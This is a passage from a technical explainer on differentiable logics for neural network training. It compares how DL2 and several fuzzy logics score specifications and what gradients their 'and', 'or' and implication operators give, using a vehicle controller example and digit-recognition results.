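The rule of Flinkow and colleagues gives a zero gradient when x is positive and y is zero or negative. In that case |x| + |y| equals x − y, so the fraction is exactly 1 and the truth degree stays at 0 under small changes to x or y.

Many classifiers first compute raw scores, which can be positive or negative, and then convert them into probabilities. Suppose a specification requires the raw score of one class to be at most that of another, and the scores are 0.3 and −0.2. The penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If training lowers the first score to 0.1, the penalty is 0.3/0.3, which is still 1, whereas DL2's penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Flinkow and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they consider only networks that output probabilities, so y can be 0 but never negative.

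A threshold of 0 causes the problem even when every output is positive. Mathematicians often move everything to one side of an inequality, which turns "t ≤ 0.1" into "t − 0.1 ≤ 0". The rewritten requirement has a penalty of 1 for every throttle level above 0.1. Thresholds close to 0 cause nearly the same problem. For t ≤ 0.001, reducing the throttle from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the penalty only from 0.993 to 0.990.

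Other equivalent ways of writing a requirement can also change its score. At t = 0.3, "t ≤ 0.1" has a penalty of 0.5, but the equivalent "1 − t ≥ 0.9" has a penalty of 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. Braking, with a penalty of 0.143, would then be the worse violation, and the Gödel logic would score the conclusion by braking alone. DL2 gives 0.2 for all three versions of the throttle requirement, but its penalty does change when an engineer rescales the units. The fuzzy penalty changes when the zero point shifts, as in a conversion from Celsius to Kelvin.

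A different comparison rule can remove the flat region. Ślusarz and colleagues list one in an appendix for the Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logics, based on tanh, a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs. Their printed formula for x ≤ y is 1 − max(tanh |x − y|, 0), which must contain an error, because it penalises comparisons that hold, giving 3 ≤ 5 a truth degree of 0.04. The formula 1 − tanh(max(x − y, 0)) would give 1 to every comparison that holds and a non-zero slope to every violation, whatever the signs of x and y. However, the score would depend on the units again, and the slope would almost vanish for gaps much larger than 3.

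A difference in training results between DL2 and a fuzzy logic can come from the comparison rule or the t-norm, since the two are separate. When a specification has a single comparison and no connectives, such as a limit on how much the output may change, all four fuzzy logics give the same penalty and differ from DL2 only in their comparison rule.

### Truth degrees and probabilities

Truth degrees and probabilities both run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. The throttle requirement's truth degree of 0.5 measures how far the output is from the limit. The requirement is certainly false, because the throttle is at 0.3 and the limit is 0.1. Fuzzy logic was developed for vague terms, such as van Krieken and colleagues' examples "tall person" and "small number". Someone can be tall to a degree even when their height is known exactly.

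Truth degrees are easy to confuse with probabilities when the network itself outputs probabilities. If a specification requires a probability of at least 0.9 for "stop sign" and the network gives 0.6, the requirement has a truth degree of 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.8. This is neither the probability that the image shows a stop sign nor the share of images that meet the requirement.

Probabilities also combine differently, because the probability that A and B both hold depends on how the two events are related. If A has probability a and B has probability b, the probability of both can lie anywhere between max(a + b − 1, 0) and min(a, b). The lower limit is the Łukasiewicz formula and the upper limit is the Gödel formula. The product formula is correct if the events are independent.

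Tosses of a fair coin illustrate all three cases, with each outcome having a value of 0.5. The probability that one toss gives both heads and tails is 0, the Łukasiewicz result. The probability that two separate coins both give heads is 0.25, the product result. The probability that one toss gives "heads and heads" is 0.5, the Gödel result. A fuzzy logic applies the same formula in all three cases because its only inputs are the two numbers, not how A and B are related. Even the product logic, which looks most like probability theory, gives "A and A" a truth degree of 0.25 when A has 0.5.

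## What does each logic's "and" and "or" tell gradient descent to change?

The derivatives of "and" and "or" determine how strongly training pushes on each part of a specification. When both parts of an "and" fail, DL2 pushes equally on both, Gödel pushes only on the worse one, and product and Yager push harder on the worse one. Łukasiewicz pushes equally on both, but only while the two violations add up to less than 1.

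### The derivatives of "and"

Let a and b be the truth degrees of A and B. The derivative of "A and B" with respect to a is the rate at which the whole statement becomes truer as A becomes truer. For DL2, the equivalent is the rate at which the total penalty falls as A's penalty falls.

The Gödel minimum has derivative 1 with respect to the smaller part and 0 with respect to the other. The product ab has derivative b with respect to a. Łukasiewicz's a + b − 1 has derivative 1 with respect to each part, but the function is flat wherever this sum is negative. DL2 adds the penalties, so the total has derivative 1 with respect to each penalty.

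Yager takes one more step. Write S for (1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p. The truth degree of "A and B" is 1 − S^(1/p) while S is below 1, and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to a is

(1 − a)^(p−1) × S^(1/p − 1) if S < 1, and 0 if S > 1.

Flinkow and colleagues' 2024 comparison appears to reverse this condition, giving the non-zero derivative where S^(1/p) is above 1. An example with p = 2 shows that it belongs where S^(1/p) is below 1. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, S is 0.65 and the truth degree is 0.194, which changes when either part changes. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, S is 1.45 and the truth degree stays at 0 under small changes to either part. Van Krieken and colleagues give the correct condition, but their version for many parts has the wrong sign on the second exponent.

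The table gives the derivatives with respect to a and b, in that order, at two points. For DL2, the truth degrees stand for penalties of 0.1 and 0.8 at the first point and 0.7 and 0.6 at the second.

| Logic | Derivative with respect to a | At (0.9, 0.2) | At (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a < b, 0 if a > b | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a + b > 1, 0 if a + b < 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
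| Product | b | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| Yager, p = 2 | (1 − a)/√S if S < 1, 0 if S > 1 | 0.124, 0.992 | 0.759, 0.651 |
| DL2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

At (0.3, 0.4) both parts are far from true, so training has the most to correct there, but Łukasiewicz has no gradient and the product logic has only a weak one. Van Krieken and colleagues criticise the product logic because its derivatives are both close to 0 when both parts are, even though the "and" is then clearly false. Yager's derivatives are large at both points, and larger for the less true part. They are undefined when both parts are fully true, because the formula then divides 0 by 0, so an implementation has to handle that case separately.

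For the controller, these derivatives are only one of two factors. The other is the slope of the comparison rule. At b = 0.6, the fuzzy rule raises the truth degree of b ≥ 0.8 by 0.816 per unit of extra braking. At t = 0.3, it raises the truth degree of t ≤ 0.1 by 1.25 per unit of throttle removed. In DL2 both slopes are 1. Multiplying the two factors gives the rate at which the penalty for "b ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.1" falls:

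| Logic | Per unit of extra braking | Per unit of throttle removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 | 1.25 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.224 | 1.202 |
| Product | 0.408 | 1.071 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.816 | 1.25 |
| DL2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the Gödel logic, the gradient doesn't push toward harder braking until the throttle has dropped to 0.133, where the truth degrees for throttle and braking are equal. From then on, the gradient switches back and forth between the two. DL2 corrects both from the start. But because it weights both violations equally, a change that worsens the larger one by 0.05 still lowers the total penalty if it reduces the smaller one by 0.06.

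### Shadow-lifting

Shadow-lifting is the requirement that improving any one part of an "and" improves the whole. Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced it in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020). They were designing rewards for systems that learn to meet requirements written in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for describing how signals should behave over time.

Their definition gives every part the same value, which can be any number except 0. An "and" has the shadow-lifting property if its derivative with respect to each part is then greater than 0. For two parts that both have truth degree c, between 0 and 1, the five logics give:

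| Logic | Derivative with respect to either part | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1 | yes |
| Product | c | yes |
| Gödel | undefined: the slope is 1 if the part gets worse and 0 if it improves | no |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if c > 0.5, 0 if c < 0.5 | no |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.707 if c > 0.293, 0 if c < 0.293 | no |

Affeldt and colleagues proved the two positive results in Coq for any number of parts. They attribute the three failures to "min" and "max", which make a function non-differentiable at some points. For Łukasiewicz and Yager, the flat region is a larger problem, because an optimiser can easily start there but rarely lands exactly on one of those points.

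Flinkow and colleagues illustrate the idea with unequal parts. An "and" of 0.1 and 0.9 should be truer than an "and" of 0.1 and 0.2, but the Gödel logic gives 0.1 for both and Łukasiewicz gives 0 for both. The product logic distinguishes them, giving 0.09 and 0.02. Capucci and colleagues strengthen the original definition by requiring the function to be differentiable and strictly increasing in each part everywhere, including where the parts differ. The product logic narrowly fails this requirement, because improving one part has no effect when the other has truth degree 0.

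Shadow-lifting depends on the sign of the derivative, not its size, so the product logic has the property even though its derivative is only 0.01 when both parts have truth degree 0.01. Varnai and Dimarogonas found that one existing STL score also had the property but rewarded improvements in single parts so strongly that it led to local minima, points where no small change helps though better solutions exist. They also proved that an "and" with shadow-lifting cannot obey all the usual laws of logic.

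The evidence that shadow-lifting improves training is mixed. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) conclude that logics with the property did better than fuzzy logics, but they acknowledge that the logics also differ in their range of values, which could explain the result. In the same experiments, the product logic performed about as well as Gödel and Yager, although it is the only one of the three with shadow-lifting.

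### Specifications with many parts

A specification often joins far more than two requirements. Fuzzy systems commonly treat "for every image" as one long "and" over the images in a training batch, so a rule about pairs of images joins 4,096 instances in a batch of 64.

The Łukasiewicz "and" of n parts has a truth degree equal to the sum of their degrees minus (n − 1), or 0 if this is negative. The gradient is therefore zero unless the average truth degree exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten parts and 0.98 for fifty. Equivalently, the penalties (1 minus each truth degree) must sum to less than 1. The possible combinations of n penalties fill an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and those that meet this condition fill 1/n! of its volume, which is half for two parts and a sixth for three.

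Yager's region with a gradient is larger because the sum of the p-th powers of the penalties has to be below 1, and powers of numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than the numbers themselves. For p = 2 and two parts, the region is a quarter of a circle, with area π/4. Van Krieken and colleagues estimated the share by simulation for several other values of p, but it has an exact formula for n parts, Γ(1 + 1/p)^n / Γ(1 + n/p), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

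| Number of parts | Łukasiewicz | Yager, p = 2 | Yager, p = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.83% | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.25% | 86.3% |

These shares count all combinations of truth degrees equally, which makes the problem look worse than it usually is in training. Under the fuzzy comparison rule, a value 5% above its limit has a penalty of only 1/41, so Łukasiewicz keeps a gradient for up to 40 such violations and loses it at 41. If each value were twice its limit, the penalty would be 1/3 and three violations would be enough to remove the gradient.

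The Gödel logic always has a gradient, but for only one part at a time. Van Krieken and colleagues call such functions single-passing. They point out that the computer still has to evaluate every part to find the worst one, which may be a legitimate exception. Under the rule that all ravens are black, for example, a raven covered in red paint would receive the whole gradient, and training would push the network to misjudge it.

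In DL2, by contrast, each violated part has a derivative of 1 regardless of how many there are, so the total gradient tends to grow with the number of violations. An engineer who adds requirements may need to reduce λ to keep the penalty from dominating the prediction loss.

In the product logic, fifty parts joined by "and", each with a truth degree of 0.9, give 0.9^50, or about 0.005. The derivative with respect to each part is 0.9^49, about 0.006, so making one part fully true raises the total by only about 0.0006. With lower truth degrees, the product can be too small to store. For example, fifty degrees of 0.1 multiply to 10^−50, which the usual 32-bit format rounds to 0.

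### The logarithm of the product

The standard remedy is to minimise minus the logarithm of the product. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the penalty becomes

−log(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ) = −log x₁ − log x₂ − … − log xₙ.

The logarithm rises with its argument, so the penalty is still lowest when the product is highest, and it is 0 exactly when every part is fully true. But the gradient for each part now depends only on that part's value. As x₁ rises, the penalty falls at the rate 1/x₁, whatever the other parts are. At (0.9, 0.2), the rates are 1.11 and 5, and at (0.3, 0.4) they are 3.33 and 2.5. For fifty parts at 0.9, the penalty is 5.27 and each part still has a rate of 1.11. Adding the logarithms also avoids the rounding problem, because the computer never forms the tiny product.

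Like DL2, this penalty adds up the contributions of the parts, but each part contributes −log x instead of a numerical gap. If x₁ to xₙ are the probabilities that a network assigns to the correct labels of n images, the sum is the cross-entropy loss, so standard classifier training already treats its data as a long "and" under the product logic.

The logarithm's penalty ranges from 0 to infinity, so it can't serve as a truth degree inside a larger fuzzy formula and only works for the outermost "and". The rate 1/x also grows without limit as x approaches 0. *sLTN* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with fuzzy logic, lists such exploding gradients as a separate fault and recommends stabilising such functions near the ends of the scale. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes the logarithm as only a partial cure for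 the product logic's weak gradients.

For example, the rewritten throttle limit "t − 0.1 ≤ 0" has a truth degree of 0 for every violation. Taking the logarithm makes the penalty infinite, and the chain rule multiplies the logarithm's infinite slope by the truth degree's zero slope. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm makes the penalty finite but leaves the gradient at 0, because the truth degree still doesn't change with t.

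Van Krieken and colleagues offer another way to handle many parts. They drop the limit at 0 from Yager's formula and average the powers instead of adding them:

1 − (((1 − x₁)^p + … + (1 − xₙ)^p)/n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the score is the average truth degree, and each part has a derivative of 1/n. With p = 2, worse parts get larger derivatives. Fifty parts at 0.9 score 0.9 for any p. The formula is no longer a t-norm, because with p = 1 a fully true part and a fully false part together score 0.5. The score still reaches 1 only when every part is fully true.

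### The derivatives of "or"

An "or" needs only one true part, so its derivatives determine which part training improves. Each t-conorm mirrors its t-norm, so the derivatives of "or" at (a, b) are those of "and" at (1 − a, 1 − b).

| Logic | Derivative with respect to a | At (0.9, 0.2) | At (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a > b, 0 if a < b | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a + b < 1, 0 if a + b > 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
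| Product | 1 − b | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Yager, p = 2 | a/√(a² + b²) if a² + b² < 1, otherwise 0 | 0.976, 0.217 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| DL2 | the penalty of B | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.7 |

For "or", Gödel, product, Yager and DL2 all give the larger gradient to the part that is closer to true, which is usually sensible. Łukasiewicz gives no gradient when the two parts have truth values of 0.9 and 0.2, because its "or" is already fully true there.

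This false satisfaction can stop training before either part of the "or" holds. Suppose the truth degrees start at 0.3 and 0.4 and can change independently. Under Łukasiewicz, training raises both at the same rate until they reach 0.45 and 0.55. Their sum is then 1, so the penalty is 0 even though neither part holds. Two parts that both start at 0.5 never change. With ten parts, a truth degree of 0.1 for each is enough to make the penalty 0. Under Yager with p = 2, training stops later, after raising 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8, where the squares add up to 1.

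The Łukasiewicz sum is correct in the common case where the truth degrees are probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. If a classifier gives "boy" and "man" a probability of 0.5 each, then "boy or man" has a probability of 1. The sum has no such justification when the truth degrees come from comparisons, such as the controller's braking and throttle limits.

The Gödel logic avoids false satisfaction, but sudden switches in its gradient can trap the optimiser. Van Krieken and colleagues give the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" with truth degrees of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. The gradient raises A until it passes 0.5, when "(not A or C)" becomes less true than "(A or B)". The gradient then lowers A again, and B and C never change. Making A and C true would satisfy the formula, as would making A false and B true. Starting from random values, gradient descent found a solution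 in 88.8% of cases.

For a different formula, "(A and B) or (C and not A)", the Gödel logic always succeeded, while Łukasiewicz succeeded in about 83.5% of cases. Almost all of the failures come from Łukasiewicz's flat region, where neither "and" has a gradient because a + b is below 1 and c is below a. This region contains exactly one sixth of all starting points.

### Multiplied penalties in DL2

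DL2 multiplies the penalties of an "or", which scales each part's gradient by the other part's penalty. If the penalties are 0.1 and 0.8, the smaller one falls eight times as fast as the larger. With small steps, the smaller penalty reaches 0 when the larger has only fallen to 0.794. If both start at the same value, they shrink together, each slowing the other as it approaches 0.

The effect becomes severe with many alternatives, because the derivative for each one is the product of all the other penalties. With ten alternatives that each have a penalty of 0.1, the derivative is 0.1^9, or one billionth, even though none of the alternatives holds. With penalties of 3, it is 3^9, or 19,683. Whether training stalls or becomes unstable can therefore depend on the units of the outputs. The product logic uses the same formula for "or" but has only the stalling problem, because its penalties never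 exceed 1.

Multiplication also creates a flat point in Fischer and colleagues' constraint that the probability p of a group of classes must be close to 0 or 1. Between the two limits, its penalty (p − ε)(1 − ε − p) has the derivative

(1 − ε − p) − (p − ε) = 1 − 2p.

This slope is 0 at p = 0.5, where the network is completely undecided and the penalty is at its highest (0.2025 with ε = 0.05). Once p differs slightly from 0.5, gradient descent moves it further away, but slowly at first. The size of the slope is only 0.02 at p = 0.51, compared with 0.8 at p = 0.9, where the constraint is nearly met. An exact tie is unlikely, and in Fischer and colleagues' experiment the labelled images provided another gradient.

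For the closely related statement "A or not A", the product logic and the Yager logic with p = 2 also have a zero derivative at a = 0.5, while the Gödel logic has a slope of magnitude 1 on either side of that point. Łukasiewicz gives a + (1 − a) = 1 for every a, so the statement always counts as fully true and never contributes a gradient.

### Van Krieken and colleagues' recommendations

Van Krieken and colleagues were the first to systematically analyze fuzzy operators for gradient descent. They tested their conclusions on MNIST with labels for only 1% of the training images. For the rest, the network learned from rules, such as "if two images show the same digit and the first is a zero, the second is a zero". Trained without the rules, it classified 95.2% of the test images correctly.

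One experiment varied only the formula that joins all instances of the rules. Another, which used rules about pairs of digits that add up to 9, varied only the "and" and "or" inside each rule. The table gives the percentage of digits that the network classified correctly.

| Logic | Joining all instances | "And" and "or" inside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 86.6 | 20.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 78.2 | 97.0 |
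| Yager, p = 2 | 83.3 | 96.8 |
| Product | 96.3 (with the logarithm) | 20.3 |

The results for joining instances match the gradient analysis, since Łukasiewicz and Yager lose their gradient when there are many parts. The averaged version of Yager, which keeps its gradient, scored 96.2 with p = 2. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that the gradient vanishes less often inside the rules because each rule has few parts. That explains why Łukasiewicz and Yager did well there, but not why product and Gödel failed.

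The rest of the setup may have caused the failure. The researchers combined each "and" and "or" with a fixed set of other operators, chosen after early trials with Yager. When they used the product logic for everything, the network reached 96.1% on the same rules. False satisfaction may even have helped Łukasiewicz and Yager. A rule about digits that add up to 9 ends in a long "or" over pairs such as (0, 9) and (1, 8). Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that the Yager "or" often reached 1, which stopped the gradient to the conclusion. In these runs, a smaller share of gradient for the conclusion was associated with higher accuracy.

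They recommend the logarithm of the product for joining many instances, and Yager with a tuned p for "and" and "or" inside a rule. For "there exists", they recommend the p-th root of the average of the truth degrees' p-th powers, with p between 1 and 2. If a single logic is used throughout, they recommend product. These recommendations are based on how well networks recognised digits from few labels. The experiments did not measure how often the networks satisfied a safety property.

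*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) also found that product generally worked best among the fuzzy logics it tested, while Gödel and Łukasiewicz had vanishing derivatives. The problem was much smaller when the logic was only an additional term in the loss, because the network could still learn from its direct predictions. Even then, training may never leave a flat region. In van Krieken and colleagues' experiments with Łukasiewicz throughout, the gradient from the rules about digits that add up to 9 stayed at zero for the entire run, and the network did no better than without the rules.

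## What does each logic's "if … then" tell gradient descent to change?

Training can fix a failed "if … then" by making the conclusion true or the premise false. DL2's gradient does both at once. For the controller, this gradient is largest with respect to the pedestrian score, which teaches the network not to recognise the pedestrian. The fuzzy logics don't change the pedestrian score as long as the premise holds, but they still give a penalty of about 0.5 when the premise is narrowly false and the controller already meets its specification.

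### Raising the conclusion or lowering the premise

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) uses the rule "all ravens are black" to explain the choice of which score to change. A network breaks this rule when it classifies an object as a raven but not as black. If "raven" is credible, training should raise the score for "black" (modus ponens). If "not black" is credible, training should lower the score for "raven" (modus tollens). The object may also be a genuine exception, since white ravens exist, but the network's outputs alone cannot show this.

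Van Krieken and colleagues argue that lowering the premise is right more often, because the world contains far more non-black objects that are not ravens than ravens. The rules in their experiments have the same imbalance. One rule is that two images that both show a zero show the same digit. If the ten digits are equally common, about 1% of random pairs consist of two zeros, so the premise is false for the other 99%.

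This argument counts all objects, but the correction only matters for those whose scores break the rule. If nine out of ten objects with a high "raven" score and a low "black" score really are ravens, raising the "black" score is right nine times out of ten, however rare ravens are.

Wrongly lowering a pedestrian score can cause a collision, while unnecessary braking usually does less harm. When the premise depends only on the network's input, training can change only the conclusion. In ACAS Xu, for example, the distance to the intruder is an input, so changing the weights can't alter it and the whole gradient goes to the conclusion.

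### Two ways to build a fuzzy "if … then"

A fuzzy implication I(a, c) depends on the truth degree a of the premise and the truth degree c of the conclusion. It must never decrease when c rises or a falls, and it must agree with ordinary logic when a and c are each 0 or 1.

An (S,N)-implication reads "if A then B" as "(not A) or B". It applies the t-conorm S to 1 − a and c:

I(a, c) = S(1 − a, c)

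In the product logic this gives (1 − a) + c − (1 − a)c, which simplifies to 1 − a + ac.

An R-implication uses the t-norm T instead. Its truth degree is the largest z for which T(a, z) ≤ c, so the premise and the rule together are never truer than the conclusion. In the product logic, the condition is az ≤ c. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.4, the largest z is 0.5. If a is at most c, z = 1 meets the condition, so the rule is fully true.

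The last two columns of the table give the rates at which the truth degree rises as training raises c or lowers a.

| Implication | Built from | Truth degree | Raising the conclusion | Lowering the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene–Dienes | Gödel "or" | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if a + c > 1, 0 if a + c < 1 | 1 if a + c < 1, 0 if a + c > 1 |
| Gödel | Gödel "and" | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0 |
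| Łukasiewicz | Łukasiewicz "or" or "and" | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 if a > c, 0 if a < c | 1 if a > c, 0 if a < c |
| Reichenbach | product "or" | 1 − a + ac | a | 1 − c |
| Goguen | product "and" | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1/a if a > c, otherwise 0 | c/a² if a > c, otherwise 0 |

The next table applies these formulas to a clear violation (a = 0.9, c = 0.2) and to a case where neither the premise nor the conclusion is credible (a = 0.1, c = 0.05). Each cell in the two middle columns gives the rate for the conclusion, then the rate for the premise. The last column shows where a and c end up if they start at 0.6 and 0.5, can change independently and move in very small steps.

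| Implication | At (0.9, 0.2) | At (0.1, 0.05) | End point from (0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene–Dienes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 1 |
| Gödel | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Reichenbach | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.95 | 0.33, 1 |
| Goguen | 1.11, 0.25 | 10, 5 | 0.55, 0.55 |

Reichenbach matches the two inferences most closely. It raises the conclusion in proportion to the premise and lowers the premise in proportion to how false the conclusion is. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that combining these changes can still give an odd result. Starting from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", training makes the model certain that the object is black because it might be a raven, while reducing "raven" to about 0.33. If a + c starts below 1, the premise reaches 0 before the conclusion reaches 1.

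The Gödel implication never lowers the premise. At a = 0.1 and c = 0.05, it raises the conclusion with a gradient of 1, although the rule hardly applies. Goguen's gradient for the conclusion is ten times as large there and grows without limit as a approaches 0. Every R-implication has zero gradient wherever a is at most c, which is at least half of all combinations. With a = 0.499 and c = 0.5, the rule counts as fully true and training stops, although neither part is clearly true or false.

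The Łukasiewicz implication can push gradient descent to lower the premise. When the premise a is greater than the conclusion c, the derivative with respect to a is −1, so lowering a raises the truth degree as fast as raising c does. Flinkow and colleagues list this derivative in a table in their 2024 comparison, but they also write that the Łukasiewicz implication can never lower the premise. That statement is correct for the Gödel implication, whose derivative with respect to the premise is 0.

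### Two functions called the Yager implication

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) defines the Yager implication as c^a. This comes from the construction I(a, c) = f⁻¹(a × f(c)) with f(x) = −ln x, since multiplying −ln c by a and then undoing the logarithm gives c^a. The function is neither an R-implication nor an (S,N)-implication, and it does not contain Yager's parameter p.

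The 2024 comparison prints the formula as c/a, which is the Goguen implication, next to derivatives of c^a. Its results show that the researchers calculated c^a. For the law "if P, then if Q then P", they report an average truth degree of 0.89 over all values of P and Q. The function c^a gives 0.886, and the Goguen implication gives exactly 1.

The truth degree c^a rises at the rate a × c^(a−1) as c rises, and at the rate −c^a × ln c as a falls. At a = 0.9 and c = 0.2, these rates are 1.06 and 0.38. The rate for the conclusion is therefore higher than Reichenbach's 0.9, although Flinkow and colleagues object that it is low when the premise is credible and the conclusion is not. A more serious problem is that this rate can be very high when neither part is credible. For example, it is about 50 at a = 0.1 and c = 0.001.

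Affeldt and colleagues use the same name for the R-implication of Yager's t-norm in their 2026 formalisation, which they carried out in Rocq, the current name of Coq. Its truth degree is 1 if a ≤ c, and otherwise

1 − ((1 − c)^p − (1 − a)^p)^(1/p)

An early table in their paper reverses the two inner terms, which would mean taking a root of a negative number, but a later table has them in the right order. Under the correct formula, if the premise has penalty u and the conclusion has a larger penalty v, the rule's penalty z satisfies u^p + z^p = v^p. At p = 1 this is the Łukasiewicz implication, and as p grows it approaches the Gödel implication.

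The two functions differ even when a and c are equal. At a = c = 0.5, c^a gives 0.71 and the R-implication gives 1. With p = 2 and c = 0.5, the R-implication's derivative with respect to c is 5.0 at a = 0.51 and 15.8 at a = 0.501, then drops to 0 when a falls to 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues warn in their longer study of fuzzy operators that these spikes make training unstable. They also analyse the (S,N)-implication of Yager's t-conorm, min(((1 − a)^p + c^p)^(1/p), 1), which has no such spikes along the line a = c.

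### The sigmoidal Reichenbach implication

In most pairs of digits, both the premise and the conclusion of a rule are false. The rule is then almost fully true, but Reichenbach still lowers the premise at a rate of 1 − c, which is close to 1. These easy cases can take up most of the total gradient. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore pass the truth degree I through an S-shaped curve:

((1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(I − 1/2)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

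The constants stretch the curve so that it still runs from 0 to 1, and s sets its steepness. When s is close to 0, the curve is almost a straight line and barely changes the truth degree. Van Krieken and colleagues print e^x instead of e^(−x), which must be an error because it would give a fully true rule a truth degree of 0.

By the chain rule, the curve multiplies both of Reichenbach's rates by its slope. For s = 9, the slope is 2.30 at I = 0.5 and only 0.10 at I = 0 and I = 1. A half-true rule therefore gets 23 times as much weight as a fully true one. A completely false rule also gets little weight, but taking the logarithm of the truth degree compensates by dividing the gradient by that degree.

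The curve multiplies both rates by the same number, so the balance between premise and conclusion stays the same. For a single pair of images, training still leads from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.33, 1). The curve only changes how much each pair contributes relative to the others.

Changing the formula that joins the pairs can have a similar effect. The averaged version of Yager with p = 2 gives each pair a gradient proportional to its violation, so a fully true rule contributes nothing. Taking the logarithm of the product does not have this effect, because dividing by a truth degree near 1 leaves the gradient almost unchanged.

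### The controller under DL2

DL2 gives the controller's specification the penalty

max(q − 0.5, 0) × (max(0.8 − b, 0) + max(t − 0.1, 0))

With q = 0.7, b = 0.6 and t = 0.3, the first factor is 0.2 and the second is 0.4. The derivative with respect to q equals the second factor, 0.4. The derivatives with respect to b and t are −0.2 and 0.2, both equal in magnitude to the first factor. A descent step of size 0.1 therefore lowers the pedestrian score by 0.04, raises braking by 0.02 and lowers the throttle by 0.02.

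The same derivatives determine the rest of the path. Let u be q − 0.5 and let v be the conclusion's penalty. With very small steps, u falls at the rate v, and v falls at the rate 2u because braking and throttle both contribute. So v² − 2u² stays at its starting value, 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. When the pedestrian score q has dropped to 0.5, u is 0 and v is still √0.08, or about 0.283. Braking has risen only to 0.66, and the throttle has fallen only to 0.24. The next step down in q satisfies the specification, and training stops.

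If the pedestrian score starts at 0.9 instead, the conclusion becomes true first. The controller reaches b = 0.8 and t = 0.1, while q falls to 0.78. DL2 therefore tends to preserve confident detections and erase those near the threshold.

These calculations assume that the three outputs can change independently. In a real network they share weights, and the prediction loss counteracts the fall in q if the training data include pedestrian labels. The derivatives also depend on units. Expressing braking in percent raises the derivative with respect to q from 0.4 to 20.2, while those for braking and throttle keep a magnitude of 0.2.

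The 2024 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues lists a different formula for DL2, y(1 − x), where x and y are the penalties of the premise and the conclusion. The formula uses 1 − x for "not x", although the same paper explains that DL2 moves each "not" inwards to the comparisons. For the controller, it gives 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.4 instead of 0.08. At q = 0.4, where the specification holds, it gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 instead of 0. If x is above 1 and the conclusion fails, the result is negative.

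Flinkow and colleagues infer from this formula's derivatives, −y and 1 − x, that DL2 cannot lower the premise and can raise the conclusion only when x is above 1. Both inferences have the wrong sign, even for that formula. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so −y increases the premise's penalty, which makes the premise less true. DL2's actual rule also lowers the premise, and this is its strongest effect in the controller.

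Affeldt and colleagues give DL2 an R-implication with the penalty max(L(B) − L(A), 0), where A is the premise and B the conclusion. At q = 0.7, L(A) is 0 and stays at 0 under small changes in q, so the penalty is 0.4 and its gradient affects only braking and throttle. At q = 0.4, L(A) is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.3, even though the controller meets its specification. This version therefore loses DL2's guarantee that the penalty is 0 exactly when the specification holds.

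### The controller under the fuzzy logics

At q = 0.7, the fuzzy comparison rule gives q ≥ 0.5 a truth degree of 1, and small changes in q don't alter it. By the chain rule, the pedestrian score therefore gets zero gradient under every fuzzy implication. All of them except the sigmoidal version pass on the conclusion's gradient unchanged, so training adjusts braking and throttle just as it would for "b ≥ 0.8 and t ≤ 0.1" alone.

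The flat region ends at the threshold. For q between 0 and 0.5, the truth degree of the premise is 2q/(q + 0.5), which is 0.889 at q = 0.4 and reaches 0 only at q = 0. The table compares the penalties at the two scores, with b = 0.6 and t = 0.3. The last three columns give the rates at which the penalty falls at q = 0.4. Each implication uses the "and" of its own logic, and c^a uses Yager's "and" with p = 2.

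| Implication | Penalty at q = 0.7 | Penalty at q = 0.4 | Lowering q | Extra braking | Less throttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| Goguen | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 1.21 |
| Reichenbach | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
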